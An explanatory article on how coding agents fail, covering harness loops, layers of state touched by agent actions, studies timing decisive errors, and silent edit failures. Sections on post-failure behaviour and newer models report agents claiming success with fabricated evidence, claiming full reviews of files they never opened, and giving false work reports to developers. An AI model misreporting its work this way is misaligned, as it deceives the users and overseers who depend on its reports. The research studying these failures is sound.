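# Coding Agents: Failures, Corrupted State, and Recovery by Snapshot and Restore

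## How a coding agent works and what it changes

A coding agent is a language model that carries out a software task by acting on a computer. It reads and edits a project's files, runs commands and tests, and continues until the task appears finished or it reaches a limit. Earlier programming assistants mainly answered questions or wrote short pieces of code for a person to paste in. A coding agent makes the changes itself, and the effects of its edits and commands remain on the computer even when the reasoning behind them turns out to be wrong.

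An old way to recover from this is to save a copy of the system while it still works and put the copy back when something breaks. The copy is called a snapshot (many papers and products say "checkpoint"), and putting it back is called a restore (also "rollback" or "rewind"). This is harder than it sounds with coding agents, because a single run can change things in several places and a snapshot brings back only what it contains.

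### One cycle of the agent

A language model on its own can only produce text. The program around it, called the harness, builds the model's input, runs the operations specified in the model's output and determines when the run ends. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code each have their own harness. Much of an agent's behavior depends on the harness. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that a harness update can change which tools are available or how a run ends while the model stays the same.

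Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in Codex. The harness first assembles the context, the text the model receives as input. General instructions and a list of tools come near the top, followed by a description of the folders the agent may write to, the current working directory and the user's request. A tool is an operation the model may request, such as running a shell command or searching the web. The harness sends the context to the model, which generates either a message to the user or a tool call, a short structured request like "run `cat README.md` in this folder". If the output is a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the call and its result to the context, and sends the whole context back to the model.

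One such exchange is a step, and the full record of a run's steps is its trajectory. Sources define "turn" differently. Bolin uses it for everything between a user's request and the final answer, which may include hundreds of tool calls, while *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a single step.

The harness has to resend the text because the model is stateless, meaning that it retains nothing between requests. At step 50, the model's only information about the task and the earlier steps is the text that the harness sends at that step. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) shows that a harness can be simple. Valente built a minimal agent, Ark, with an 18-line main loop that requests a tool call from the model, runs it, adds the result to a list, and repeats. With OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini as the model, Ark solved 8 of 10 small maintenance tasks.

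That text cannot grow forever, because every model has a maximum input size. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a loop shared by three harnesses, Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw. After each tool result, the harness checks whether the context has passed a threshold. If it has, the harness compacts the context by replacing the long history with a shorter stand-in. So in a long run, the harness removes text from the context even when nothing has gone wrong.

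The loop normally ends when the model replies without requesting a tool. Most harnesses also set limits on a run. SuperCoder, the harness in *Code Isn't Memory* (2026), stopped a run after a fixed number of steps or 30 minutes. The state of the files after a limit stops a run depends on the agent's tools. Ark's tools can list, read and search files and run tests, and the model submits all its edits at the end as one patch (a file listing the lines to change). A run that hits Ark's limit therefore leaves the source code unchanged. SuperCoder's tools write files and execute shell commands during the run, so a limit can stop a run after only some of its edits have been made.

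Tool calls usually run in a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine that keeps a bad command from damaging the rest of the computer. The sandbox is optional, and it can leave some tools uncovered. Bolin notes that Codex sandboxes only the shell tool it supplies, not the tools users add through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface for connecting agents to outside programs and services.

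### Four layers of state

Suppose a small wholesaler has a web application that tracks its stock, and the owner asks a coding agent to add automatic reordering. When an item runs low, the application should order more from the supplier and pay for it. The agent edits three project files: `models.py`, which describes the data; `reorder.py`, which holds the new logic; and `requirements.txt`, which lists the libraries the application needs. It then upgrades the payment library because the old version lacks a function the feature needs.

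Next the agent migrates the database, which means changing the structure of tables that already hold data. It adds a `reorder_level` column to the table of items. The application uses SQLite, a database engine that keeps its tables in a single file, here `stock.db`, which is stored outside the project folder. Finally the agent tests the feature by calling the remote payment service, which charges the wholesaler's card $40.

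These actions change four layers of state, and every one of them leaves a trace in the context as well as its effect elsewhere.

| Action | Context | Project files | Rest of the machine | Outside services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit three files | Text of the edits | New contents of all three | No change | No change |
| Upgrade the library | Command and installer output | No change | New version of the package | No change |
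| Migrate the database | Command and its result | No change | New column in `stock.db` | No change |
| Call the payment service | Request and response | No change | No change | A $40 charge |

The project files are the source code and the other files in the project folder. The rest of the machine covers everything else inside the sandbox, such as installed packages, local databases and running programs. Running programs keep part of their state only in memory. This is called process state, and copying the files on disk does not capture it. For example, if the wholesaler's web server was already running when the agent upgraded the library, it may well keep using the old version, which it loaded at startup, until someone restarts it. The last layer is outside services, which belong to someone else. A change there is an external effect, and reversing it takes a compensating action, which is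 a new operation such as a refund.

*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) uses a slightly different division, separating the context from the environment and dividing the environment into local state (files and processes in the sandbox) and remote state (whatever external services hold). For coding agents in particular, it is useful to separate source code from other local state, because the tools programmers normally use to undo changes usually don't cover packages, databases or running servers.

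Predicting which layer a tool call will affect is often hard. In the command-line runs that Wu and colleagues recorded, 60.4% of tool calls were shell commands, and a command that starts a Python script looks the same whether the script prints a number, rewrites a database or launches a server. More than three quarters of the steps in their study changed nothing in the sandbox that a recovery would need, since agents spend much of their time reading. The remaining steps are scattered among these, with no reliable label to identify them.

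The context differs from the other three layers because it is only a description of them. When the agent adds the column, SQLite writes to `stock.db`, and the harness separately appends text to the context reporting that the command succeeded. Deleting that text shortens what the model receives at the next step but does not change the other layers. The column is still in the table, the library is still at its new version, and the payment company, whose computers never had access to the context, still has a record of a $40 charge. Guo and colleagues point out that when a harness lets a user rewind the conversation, the rewind does not undo a database update.

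Deleting part of the context can also cause harm, because the model then works from a description that no longer matches the machine. With the migration gone from its context, the agent may try to add the column again. That mistake does little harm, since SQLite rejects a duplicate column with an error message, but a second payment might go through. Restoring the old files without changing the context also creates a mismatch. The model then reads a history of edits that no longer exist, which Guo and colleagues warn can mislead it. They propose keeping the record of what the agent tried and adding a note on what the machine now contains.

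Wu and colleagues tested how much of a run's progress sits outside the context. They took 50 command-line tasks that an agent had already solved, interrupted each run once at a random point, and resumed it with the conversation history alone. When they replayed the agent's original commands from that point, only 6% of the tasks were solved. With a live model in control, 28% were solved, presumably because the model could sometimes notice that something was missing and rebuild it. The replay figure better isolates the effect of the missing state, since a live model may fail a task it solved before. In both conditions, the agent had a complete account of its earlier work but usually could not finish, because the files, packages and processes described in that account were gone.

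### Errors and failures

An error is a wrong step, and a failure is an unsuccessful run. One often occurs without the other. Suppose the wholesaler's agent makes an error in the migration and sets every item's reorder level to zero, so that stock will never run low enough to trigger an order. The run can still succeed if the agent checks the table ten steps later and corrects the zeros. If it never checks, the run fails, even though every command reported success.

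Error messages are an unreliable sign that an agent has made a mistake. Programmers routinely run a test that they expect to fail, to confirm that a bug exists before fixing it, and an agent that does the same has made no mistake. The migration with the zeros, however, is harmful and produces no error message. A system that watched only for error messages would react to the failing test and miss the migration.

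An analyst reviewing a failed run may be able to identify the decisive error, the step that determined that the run would fail. The run may continue long after that step. Lock-in is the step after which the analyst finds no correct recovery in the rest of the trajectory. A retry can be a fresh attempt, which starts from the task's original state, or a restored attempt, which starts from a snapshot taken partway through an earlier attempt. Either kind needs an acceptance check, usually a set of tests or a person's review, to establish that the work is good enough to stop, and this check can also be wrong.

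### Two benchmarks

Researchers mostly study these questions on standard collections of tasks, where the acceptance check is fixed in advance. In *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), an agent receives a codebase and the text of a real bug report or feature request from the code-hosting site GitHub, and must write a patch that resolves it. The patch succeeds if it applies cleanly and all the associated tests pass, both those that failed before the original developers' fix and those that guard existing behaviour. The original set has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Many studies use SWE-bench Verified, which *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) describes as a human-curated subset of 500 tasks with clearer problem statements and more reliable tests.

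Terminal-Bench tests agents on whole jobs at the command line, such as compiling a program, training a model or configuring a system. Each task consists of a written instruction, a container to work in, a set of tests and a reference solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026). The tests check the end result, not the agent's account of its work. Since version 3.0, the Terminal-Bench team has run the tests in a separate container that receives only the files the agent produced, partly to make cheating harder.

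SWE-bench scores a patch to the project files, so an agent could destroy every database on its machine and still get full marks. Terminal-Bench can detect more of that damage because the files it grades include database copies and virtual machine disk images as well as source code. Neither benchmark's score would reflect an unintended payment to a live outside company.

### How long agents work alone

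Wu and colleagues report an expected run length of 117 steps on Terminal-Bench and a median step time of 3.34 seconds. Some runs now last for hours. The Terminal-Bench team gave every task in version 4.0 an eight-hour limit and found that the strongest models rarely or never reached it.

The most recent figures for work outside benchmarks are OpenAI's estimates of how often coding agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. These hours are estimates of human effort and are a poor guide to how long the agent ran.

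The share of longer tasks that agents finish unaided has more than doubled in seven months but is still well under half. Many of the other tasks also end well, but with help from a person. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that in OpenAI's earlier data, which ran to the summer, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. The person may not be watching when the agent takes a wrong step, though. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes the company's researchers as using agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once.

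## When and why coding agents fail

Designers of recovery systems need to know when a failed run went wrong and whether there was still time to save it. A benchmark score records only whether the run succeeded. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) went through failed runs step by step to find out more.

The researchers combined three harnesses (MiniSWE, OpenHands and Terminus2) with seven models and ran them on a 240-task version of Terminal-Bench. The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Devstral 2, Kimi K2 Instruct and Qwen3 Coder 480B. The full grid was 5,040 runs, but 1,197 ended early, mostly because of infrastructure problems, leaving 3,843. To compare all 21 combinations on the same tasks, the researchers narrowed the set to 89 tasks and 1,794 runs, of which 1,184 failed and 610 succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, then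 two people read every failed run and decided each label. All seven models date from 2025, so newer studies matter for judging which findings still hold.

### Three points in a failed run

Looking back over each failed run, the annotators marked the decisive error, which need not be the first error, and the lock-in step. They also marked the first visible sign, the step where something observable, such as an error message or a failed check, showed that the run had gone wrong.

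The median decisive error came at step 7, the median lock-in at about step 12 and the median first visible sign at about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so the typical decisive error came about a quarter of the way through. More than a quarter of failed runs had no visible sign, and the median for the first visible sign excludes them.

Zhao and colleagues measured the gap between the decisive error and lock-in within each run and found a median of one step. This leaves less time for a rescue than the five steps between the median decisive error and the median lock-in would suggest. The difference between two medians is generally not the median of the differences. For example, if three runs have decisive errors at steps 3, 7 and 20 and lock-in at steps 12, 8 and 20, the medians are steps 7 and 12, but the gaps are 9, 1 and 0 steps, with a median of 1.

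The number of steps between the decisive error and lock-in varies widely. In 39.1% of failed runs, both came on the same step, while 239 runs, about a fifth, stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. Rescue during a run is therefore often possible but hard to time. An automatic monitor that read these runs as they unfolded seldom caught a failure before lock-in.

### A directory change that failed silently

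One annotated run shows how far apart the three points can be. GPT-5, working in Terminus2, had to build a website inside an existing git repository, a folder whose version history git keeps in a hidden `.git` subfolder. At step 2, the agent ran a combined command to search for `.git`, work out which folder contained it, and move there with `cd`.

The terminal printed nothing. Since `cd` normally prints nothing when it works, the agent assumed it had worked, but it was still in `/app`, outside the repository. The search probably found nothing. In that case, the command that works out the folder name receives an empty name and returns a dot, which stands for the current folder, so `cd` succeeds without changing folders.

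This was the decisive error. The annotators placed lock-in at step 6, when the agent tried to set up a git branch, again saw no output, and began building the site in `/app`. It wrote every page there over the next 16 steps without seeing an error message. At step 23 it tried to add the finished pages to the repository, and the command failed because the folder was not a git repository.

Running `pwd`, which prints the current folder, would have exposed the mistake at step 3. A snapshot taken at step 10 would have captured a project that looked healthy but was in the wrong place. Lock-in means only that the agent never made a correct recovery, not that the damage was beyond repair. In this case, moving the pages into the right folder at step 23 would presumably have been easy.

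### Rerunning failed runs from the middle

Labels like these depend on a reader's judgment about which step mattered. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, used an experiment instead. They rebuilt the state of a failed run after a given step, let the same agent continue from there many times, and counted how often it succeeded. If the agent succeeds half the time from just before a step and never from just after it, that step caused the failure. They did this for 47 failed runs on SWE-bench Verified, using the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B and more than 15,000 continuations.

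The results support the finding that failures start early. The largest drop in the chance of success came at a median of 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came at or before the agent's first edit. In one run on the plotting library matplotlib, a file search at step 6 led the agent to focus on the wrong class. The agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations from before that step and in none of 32 from after it. The search changed nothing on the machine, so a system that looked only for damaged files would have found nothing to repair.

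The evidence that failures come from a single decisive error is weaker. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell over several steps, and no single step accounted for half of the loss. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used human labels on 2,518 runs and found no single turning point in about 43% of failures. Its evidence overlaps with that of Zhao and colleagues because both teams drew on the same public collection of runs.

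The time left to rescue a run also looks longer in the rerun experiment. Shen and colleagues found a median of six steps between the largest drop and the point of no return, defined as the step from which they were statistically confident that the chance of success stayed below 15%. The six-step and one-step figures are not directly comparable, because the tasks and definitions differ and the rerun sample includes only tasks that the agent sometimes solves. Still, one step is probably too low a general estimate.

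The experiment also casts doubt on hindsight labels in general. When four OpenAI models read the 47 runs and looked for the first mistake, only 7 of their 188 answers named the step where the chance of success dropped most. A human annotator did somewhat better, but at 5 of the 10 labeled steps that the researchers tested, the chance of success did not fall at all. However, these readers were looking for the first mistake rather than the decisive error, and in simulations the rerun method itself found the exact step only 28% of the time. The annotators in the Terminal-Bench study agreed closely on their three time points, with scores of at least 0.94 where 1 is perfect, but their agreement does not show that a retry from just before the chosen step would have worked.

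### Why the decisive errors happen

Zhao and colleagues sorted the decisive errors by what triggered them.

| Category | Cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of available information (57.9%) | Acting on an unchecked assumption | 30.7% |
| | Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| | Misreading output or an error message | 4.4% |
| | Continuing despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
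| | Acting before a basic check | 3.7% |
| Lack of competence (32.8%) | Missing knowledge of a subject or tool | 24.0% |
| | Sound plan, poor execution | 8.8% |
| Environment (9.4%) | Outside obstacle | 8.8% |
| | Other | 0.6% |

Misuse of available information was the largest category for all 21 combinations of model and harness, with shares from 44% to 80%. In these cases the agent already had what it needed to avoid the error, or could have found it with a simple check.

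The most common cause of failure is an unchecked assumption. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder, `/srv/shared`, with particular access rules. It first tried `sudo`, which runs commands with administrator rights, and got an error saying that `sudo` was not found. This meant only that the program was not installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission.

Its next command showed otherwise. The agent tried to create the folder without `sudo` and then add a user group with `sudo`, with the second step set to run only if the first succeeded. The error came from the second step, so the folder already existed. The agent missed this, built another folder under its home directory, gave it the access rules and checked them carefully. The home directory was `/root`, so the agent was most likely running as the administrator all along.

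Misuse of information and lack of competence are hard to tell apart, since one could say either that the agent ignored what the message meant or that it did not know. The distinction matters for recovery because a retry that begins by testing an assumption can fix a false belief, but a retry by the same model may well run into the same gap in its knowledge.

Competence seems to matter more on harder programming tasks. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, compared 9,374 runs by 19 agents, each a pairing of a harness with one or more models, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. There were 55 tasks that no agent solved. Twelve of these needed at most ten changes in a single file, and human annotators had rated all twelve as taking under an hour. The best agents found the right file in all twelve and edited it in ten. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*,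 report a similar pattern on two harnesses. In 60–69% of failures, the agent edited the correct functions but still produced a wrong patch.

Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute the failures in ten of the twelve tasks to poor judgment about where in a program's structure a fix belongs. One bug made matplotlib save a figure at twice its proper resolution on certain screens, so the resolution doubled again each time someone saved and reopened it. The best agent understood the doubling and tried to prevent it by changing four files that handle displays. The correct fix was to change three lines in the code that saves the figure so that it stored the original resolution. Checking the environment more might not have helped, since the agent had the facts but changed the wrong part of the code.

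### What agents do after lock-in

Few agents stop when a run is lost. The table shows what agents in the failed Terminal-Bench runs mainly did after lock-in. Wasted steps are all the steps they took after lock-in.

| Main activity after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
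| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that cannot change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Repairing the wrong problem and repeating a failed approach together account for 68% of the wasted steps. An agent doing either looks busy, and each repair may be reasonable given its assumptions. It also keeps changing the sandbox, which leaves more to undo later.

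Rahman and colleagues measured how strongly errors cluster. In software engineering tasks, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. Some of this difference comes from one error causing the next, and some probably comes from difficult stretches of a task, where an agent would make several mistakes anyway.

Fabrication is more common than it appears in the table, which counts only the main activity in each run. Of all failed runs, 26% contained a claim of success backed by false evidence. Of these fabrications, 84% began at or after lock-in, and the median one began on the lock-in step. Zhao and colleagues conclude that fabrication is a response to failure, not a cause.

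### False claims of success by newer models

Models released in 2026 also make false claims about their work, even when nothing has gone wrong. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, to review sets of files. The tasks were feasible, and every set fit within the models' input limits. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line found only in that file appeared in a tool's output.

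By that generous standard, agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs the agent claimed to have done a full review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. The combined rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. These figures show that agents misreport work they could have finished, which makes false reporting harder to explain as something agents do only when they are stuck. They do not show that fabrication has increased since 2025, because leaving files out of a review is milder than inventing test results. Agents that wrongly claimed a full review also missed more of the defects planted in the files, 58.2% against 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

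The problem also appears in everyday programming. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports that agents gave to developers in real sessions and found that 37.24% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In a separate set of claims that agents later admitted were wrong, overstated success was by far the most common kind. One agent said it had repaired a database's missing tables, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent's new routine was discarding every database command because each one began with a comment.

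Agents' admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared coding agents' final reports with records of what they had done. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. The sample is small, but it suggests that a harness can reasonably act on an agent's admission of failure but needs to check a claim of success separately.

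### How successful runs differ

Most runs that contain an error fail, although errors are common in successful runs too. In the Terminal-Bench study, 71% of the 610 successful runs, or about 433, recovered from at least one error. All 1,184 failed runs contained a decisive error, so only about 27% of the roughly 1,617 runs with an error succeeded. Rahman and colleagues put the figure at 30.5%, using a somewhat different definition of a mistake and partly the same runs.

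Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts at repair. Error signals were visible at almost the same rate in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but agents responded to at least one before lock-in during 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed ones.

Part of that last difference comes from how Zhao and colleagues made the comparison. A successful run never locks in, so the agent has the whole run to respond, whereas many failed runs locked in before any signal appeared. Responding to errors very likely helps, but the two percentages overstate how much.

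The quality of feedback also affects whether agents recover from mistakes. Rahman and colleagues found that agents on software engineering tasks overlooked 76% of their first mistakes in their own reasoning but still solved 72% of the tasks, because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. On terminal tasks, where feedback was poorer, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19%. The researchers describe these recovery figures as directional because the samples are small. They suggest that giving an agent good tests may help it recover more than prompting it to reflect.

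### Working habits, models and harnesses

Mehtiyev and Assunção looked for habits associated with success in 19 agents that attempted the same 500 tasks, so differences in task difficulty cannot explain differences between the agents. Agents that read more code before their first edit solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match), as did agents that spent more of their steps on tests and other checks (0.50). Agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer tasks (−0.78).

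The strength of the model may explain much of this. Claude 3 Opus began editing at once on every task and solved 15.1% of them, while agents using the much newer Claude Opus 4.5 read for about nine steps first and solved nearly 80%. But the two models differ in far more than how long they read before editing. An agent built on ByteDance's Doubao model was an exception to the pattern, spending only 0.1% of its steps on checks and solving 78.5% of the tasks. Each agent worked the same way on small and large tasks, so the study cannot show that a given agent would do better by working differently.

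The study attributes most of the difference between agents to the model. In the SWE-agent harness, switching models changed the success rate by up to 51.5 percentage points. Moving a model from SWE-agent to OpenHands had a smaller effect, especially for newer models. The rate changed by 19.4 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.8 for Claude 4 Sonnet. But the 3.8-point change understates the harness's effect, because Claude 4 Sonnet reached 76.8% in a third harness, EPAM-AI, ten points above its rate in SWE-agent.

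The choice of harness can greatly affect how many tasks a small model solves. In *Pairing Matters*, Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) ran three lightweight models in six harnesses on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 63 tasks in OpenHands, 22 in SWE-agent and 19 in AutoCodeRover, and the main types of failure also changed with the harness. Across all six harnesses it solved 79 different tasks, so it was capable of solving at least 16 of the tasks it failed in OpenHands.

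### Run length

Early studies of agent trajectories suggested that long runs were a sign of failure. In 2025, Bouzenia and Pradel analyzed 120 runs by three agents and described repetitive loops. The same year, Majgaonkar and colleagues found that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent.

Mehtiyev and Assunção found that all 19 agents they studied had longer failed runs than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But agents take more steps on hard tasks and also fail them more often, so difficulty alone could explain the difference. To control for difficulty, the researchers compared different agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not. On these tasks the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for the failed ones.

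This does not mean that longer runs are better. Comparing agents on the same task controls for difficulty but introduces differences between agents, and stronger agents may simply be more thorough. Researchers would need many runs of the same agent on the same task to learn what a long run means, and this study had only one run of each combination. Length is also a poor guide to what an agent is doing. On a one-line fix in the web framework Django, Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 actions and succeeded with a single edit to the source code, while GPT-4 took 36 and failed after edits that produced 28 syntax errors.

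Newer models vary even more in how many actions they take. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) analyzed 143,209 runs and found that, in the same general-purpose harness, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8 actions per task and Claude Opus 5 averaged 47.6. Those two ran at different reasoning-effort settings, which also have a large effect. Raising the setting from medium to very high took GPT-5.5 from 24.2 actions to 43.4. A harness that treated 40 actions as a sign of trouble would interrupt an average Opus 5 run, but it would not react to GPT-5.6 Sol until the run was about three times its usual length.

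## Misplaced, incomplete and overwritten edits

An agent can choose the right change and still damage a file, because the harness has to determine from the model's text which file to edit, where to edit it, and what to write there. Harnesses use several formats for these edits, and whether a bad edit produces an error message or silently damages the file depends largely on the format.

### How text becomes a change on disk

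The simplest format is a whole-file rewrite. The model generates the complete new text of a file, and the harness writes it over the old one. The model cannot pick the wrong place for an edit, but it has to copy every line that should stay. It may drop a function, or replace code with a comment like "the rest stays the same", which the harness then saves to the file. A rewrite also erases anything another person changed after the model read the file. Even so, *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025) found whole-file output more stable overall than shorter formats, although o4-mini's scores with whole files and with search-and-replace blocks were within two points of each other.

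With search and replace, the model quotes a passage from the file and supplies new text, and the harness finds the passage and replaces it with the new text. Claude Code and most other harnesses work this way, according to the programmer Can Bölük, writing as _can1357 (2026), in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*. In the open-source harness OpenCode, the edit tool returns an error if the passage is missing or occurs more than once, according to its tool instructions, which appear in *AT-AT* (2026). A missing passage often means that the model got a space wrong or quoted text that its own earlier edit had changed. Short quotes often match more than one passage. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) converted 97 known-correct edits to search and replace, and 11 failed, all because the quoted text occurred more than once. A program chose those quotes, and a model that quoted more of the surrounding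 lines would avoid some of the failures.

A patch lists the lines to remove and the lines to add, usually with some unchanged lines around them to show where they belong. In OpenAI's *Apply Patch*, a guide for people who build harnesses, each call creates, updates or deletes one file, and the harness reports whether it succeeded. Patch formats have strict rules, and models often break them when they weren't trained on that format. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) found that patches applied by line number alone were far less accurate than whole-file output, even when the model could see the line numbers beside the code.

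Agents also edit files with shell commands such as `sed`, which replaces text that matches a pattern. If the wholesaler's agent replaced "stock" with "inventory" throughout the project, it would also change `stock.db` to `inventory.db` in the database path, and SQLite would normally create an empty database there the next time the application connected. `sed` also reports success when its pattern matches nothing. *AgentLens* (2026) describes unstable editing in 11 of 32 reviewed sessions, including three in which `sed` or another bulk replacement corrupted code.

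### How often edits fail

Strong models' search-and-replace edits are rarely rejected. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim et al.) analyzed SWE-agent runs and found that 98.8% of GPT-5's 1,467 replacements on SWE-bench Verified were accepted, as were 98.4% of Qwen3-Coder-480B's. The rate for the smaller Qwen3-32B was 92.6%, and only 83.5% on PolyBench Verified, a benchmark that covers four programming languages.

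*CODESTRUCT* (Kim, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a paper with the same lead author, reports 0.85 edit errors per task for GPT-5, more than twenty times what the success rates imply, and 13 for Qwen3-32B, about eleven times what they imply. The models, harness, benchmark and solve rates all match, so the difference probably comes from how errors were counted. *CODESTRUCT* searched the logs for the tool's name followed by "error" or "fail", a pattern that could also match code or output that only mentions an error.

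Patches fail much more often with models that do not know the format. Bölük gave sixteen models 180 small bugs to fix in files from the React codebase, and Codex's patch format failed 50.7% of the time for Grok 4 and 46.2% for GLM-4.7. Bölük was also testing their own new edit format, so others should repeat the comparison, but bias in the test would not easily explain failure rates this high.

Newer models can also be worse than older ones at an unfamiliar format. *Better Models* (Ronacher, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added invented fields such as `requireUnique` to edit calls in the open-source harness Pi, which rejected the calls. Older Claude models did not have the problem. In the calls that Ronacher inspected, the edit itself was correct. Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time when it continued one user's session, but never on a simple fresh request. Ronacher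 suspects that the newer models learned this from training in a harness like Claude Code, which discards unknown fields. Turning on strict mode, which stops the model from generating undefined fields, removed the failures.

An edit that goes to the wrong place without an error is worse than a rejected edit, which wastes a step or two but is reported to the agent. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) measured how edit formats behave when a file no longer matches what the model read. The study took 640 edits to 224 Python files, determined the correct result of each in advance, and then altered the edits, for example by changing the indentation or shifting lines.

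| How the harness finds the place | Applied correctly | Silently wrong | Silently wrong, edits in several parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact quoted text | 17.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Quoted text, ignoring whitespace | 57.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Closest similar text | 97.7% | 2.3% | 39.3% |
| Patch with context lines | 37.5–53.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% | 100% |

If a file gains one extra line above the target, an instruction like "replace lines 40–52" overwrites the wrong code. Exact matching never overwrote the wrong code, but it refused most of the disturbed edits, so the agent would have had to read the file again. Looser matching recovered nearly all the single edits but failed badly on edits in several parts, which had less text to match in each part. Exact matching also has to refuse ambiguous matches to avoid misplaced edits. When the harness took the first match it found, about 2%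 of the edits written as quoted text landed in the wrong place.

These disturbances were artificial, so the percentages measure how each format reacts to a changed file, not how often files change. The results still matter for recovery because, as Althoubi points out, a misplaced edit produces no error to trigger a rollback.

### A rename that stops after two files

Even when every edit works, a change that spans several files can stop partway. Suppose `models.py` in the wholesaler's application defines a function called `stock_level`, and both `reorder.py` and `invoices.py` call it. The agent starts renaming it to `available_stock`. It edits `models.py` and `reorder.py`, but a time limit ends the run before the agent reaches `invoices.py`.

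Both edited files are valid Python and work together, so automatic reordering runs and its tests pass. If the web server was already running, invoices may also work until someone restarts it, because the server still has the old code in memory. After a restart, if `invoices.py` imports `stock_level` by name at the top of the file, Python raises an error as soon as it loads the file, which may stop the whole application from starting. If the file refers to `models.stock_level` only where it needs the number, the application starts normally and fails when someone creates an invoice.

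If an agent starts a second attempt from these files without the first attempt's context, it finds the new name in two places and the old name in one. Nothing on disk records that a rename was under way. A git diff against the last commit shows the two edits that were made but not the missing one. The agent may reasonably conclude that somebody forgot to write `stock_level`, and may add the function to `models.py`. The application then has two functions for the same quantity, and a later fix to one will not change the other. Or the agent may look up the definition, see the new name, run the reordering tests and decide that the rename is finished.

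Keeping the old context does not always help. If the harness stopped after writing `reorder.py` but before recording the result, the agent will retry the replacement and get an error that the old text is missing. It may then conclude that it has the wrong file.

Harnesses differ in how they handle such a group of edits. OpenAI tells developers to choose between undoing every patch if one fails and letting each file succeed or fail separately. With the second option, half-finished renames are to be expected.

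### Correct patches that agents later spoiled

An agent can also ruin good work without being interrupted. Kim and colleagues use the term "coherence collapse" for runs in which the agent reaches the right code and then abandons or breaks its own progress. Across seven models in SWE-agent, they had 1,607 failed runs on SWE-bench Verified with enough data to analyze. In 914 of these, the agent edited at least half of the functions changed in the original developers' fix but still produced a wrong patch. Coherence collapse accounts for 363 of those 914 runs (39.7%), or 22.6% of all 1,607.

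Most of the 363 runs probably never contained a correct patch. The researchers classified 266 as thrashing, meaning that the agent edited the right file at least three times without getting close to the developers' fix. In one of these, GPT-5 edited Django's date-parsing code twice, failed at two more edits because its earlier ones had removed the text it was quoting, and then moved to an unrelated file. The other 97 runs got close at some point. A detailed comparison found that 25 of them had nearly reproduced the developers' changes and five had matched them exactly. Those five intermediate patches all passed the full tests when the researchers resubmitted them.

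The share of coherence collapse also depends on the researchers' cutoffs. It was 39.7% with the cutoffs they chose, but slightly different ones gave shares between 36% and 56%. The five exact matches do not depend on the cutoffs, but they make up only 0.3% of the analyzed failures.

In one of the five, Qwen3-32B had to stop Django from enforcing a maximum length on text fields that have none, and at step 34 it added the correct check. Fourteen steps later it made the same fix again by replacing a larger block of code, and the replacement left out a line that stored another of the field's settings. That broke text fields, and the final patch contained only a script for reproducing the bug. The harmful edit was a valid search and replace, so a harness that checked only that the search text matched would have accepted it.

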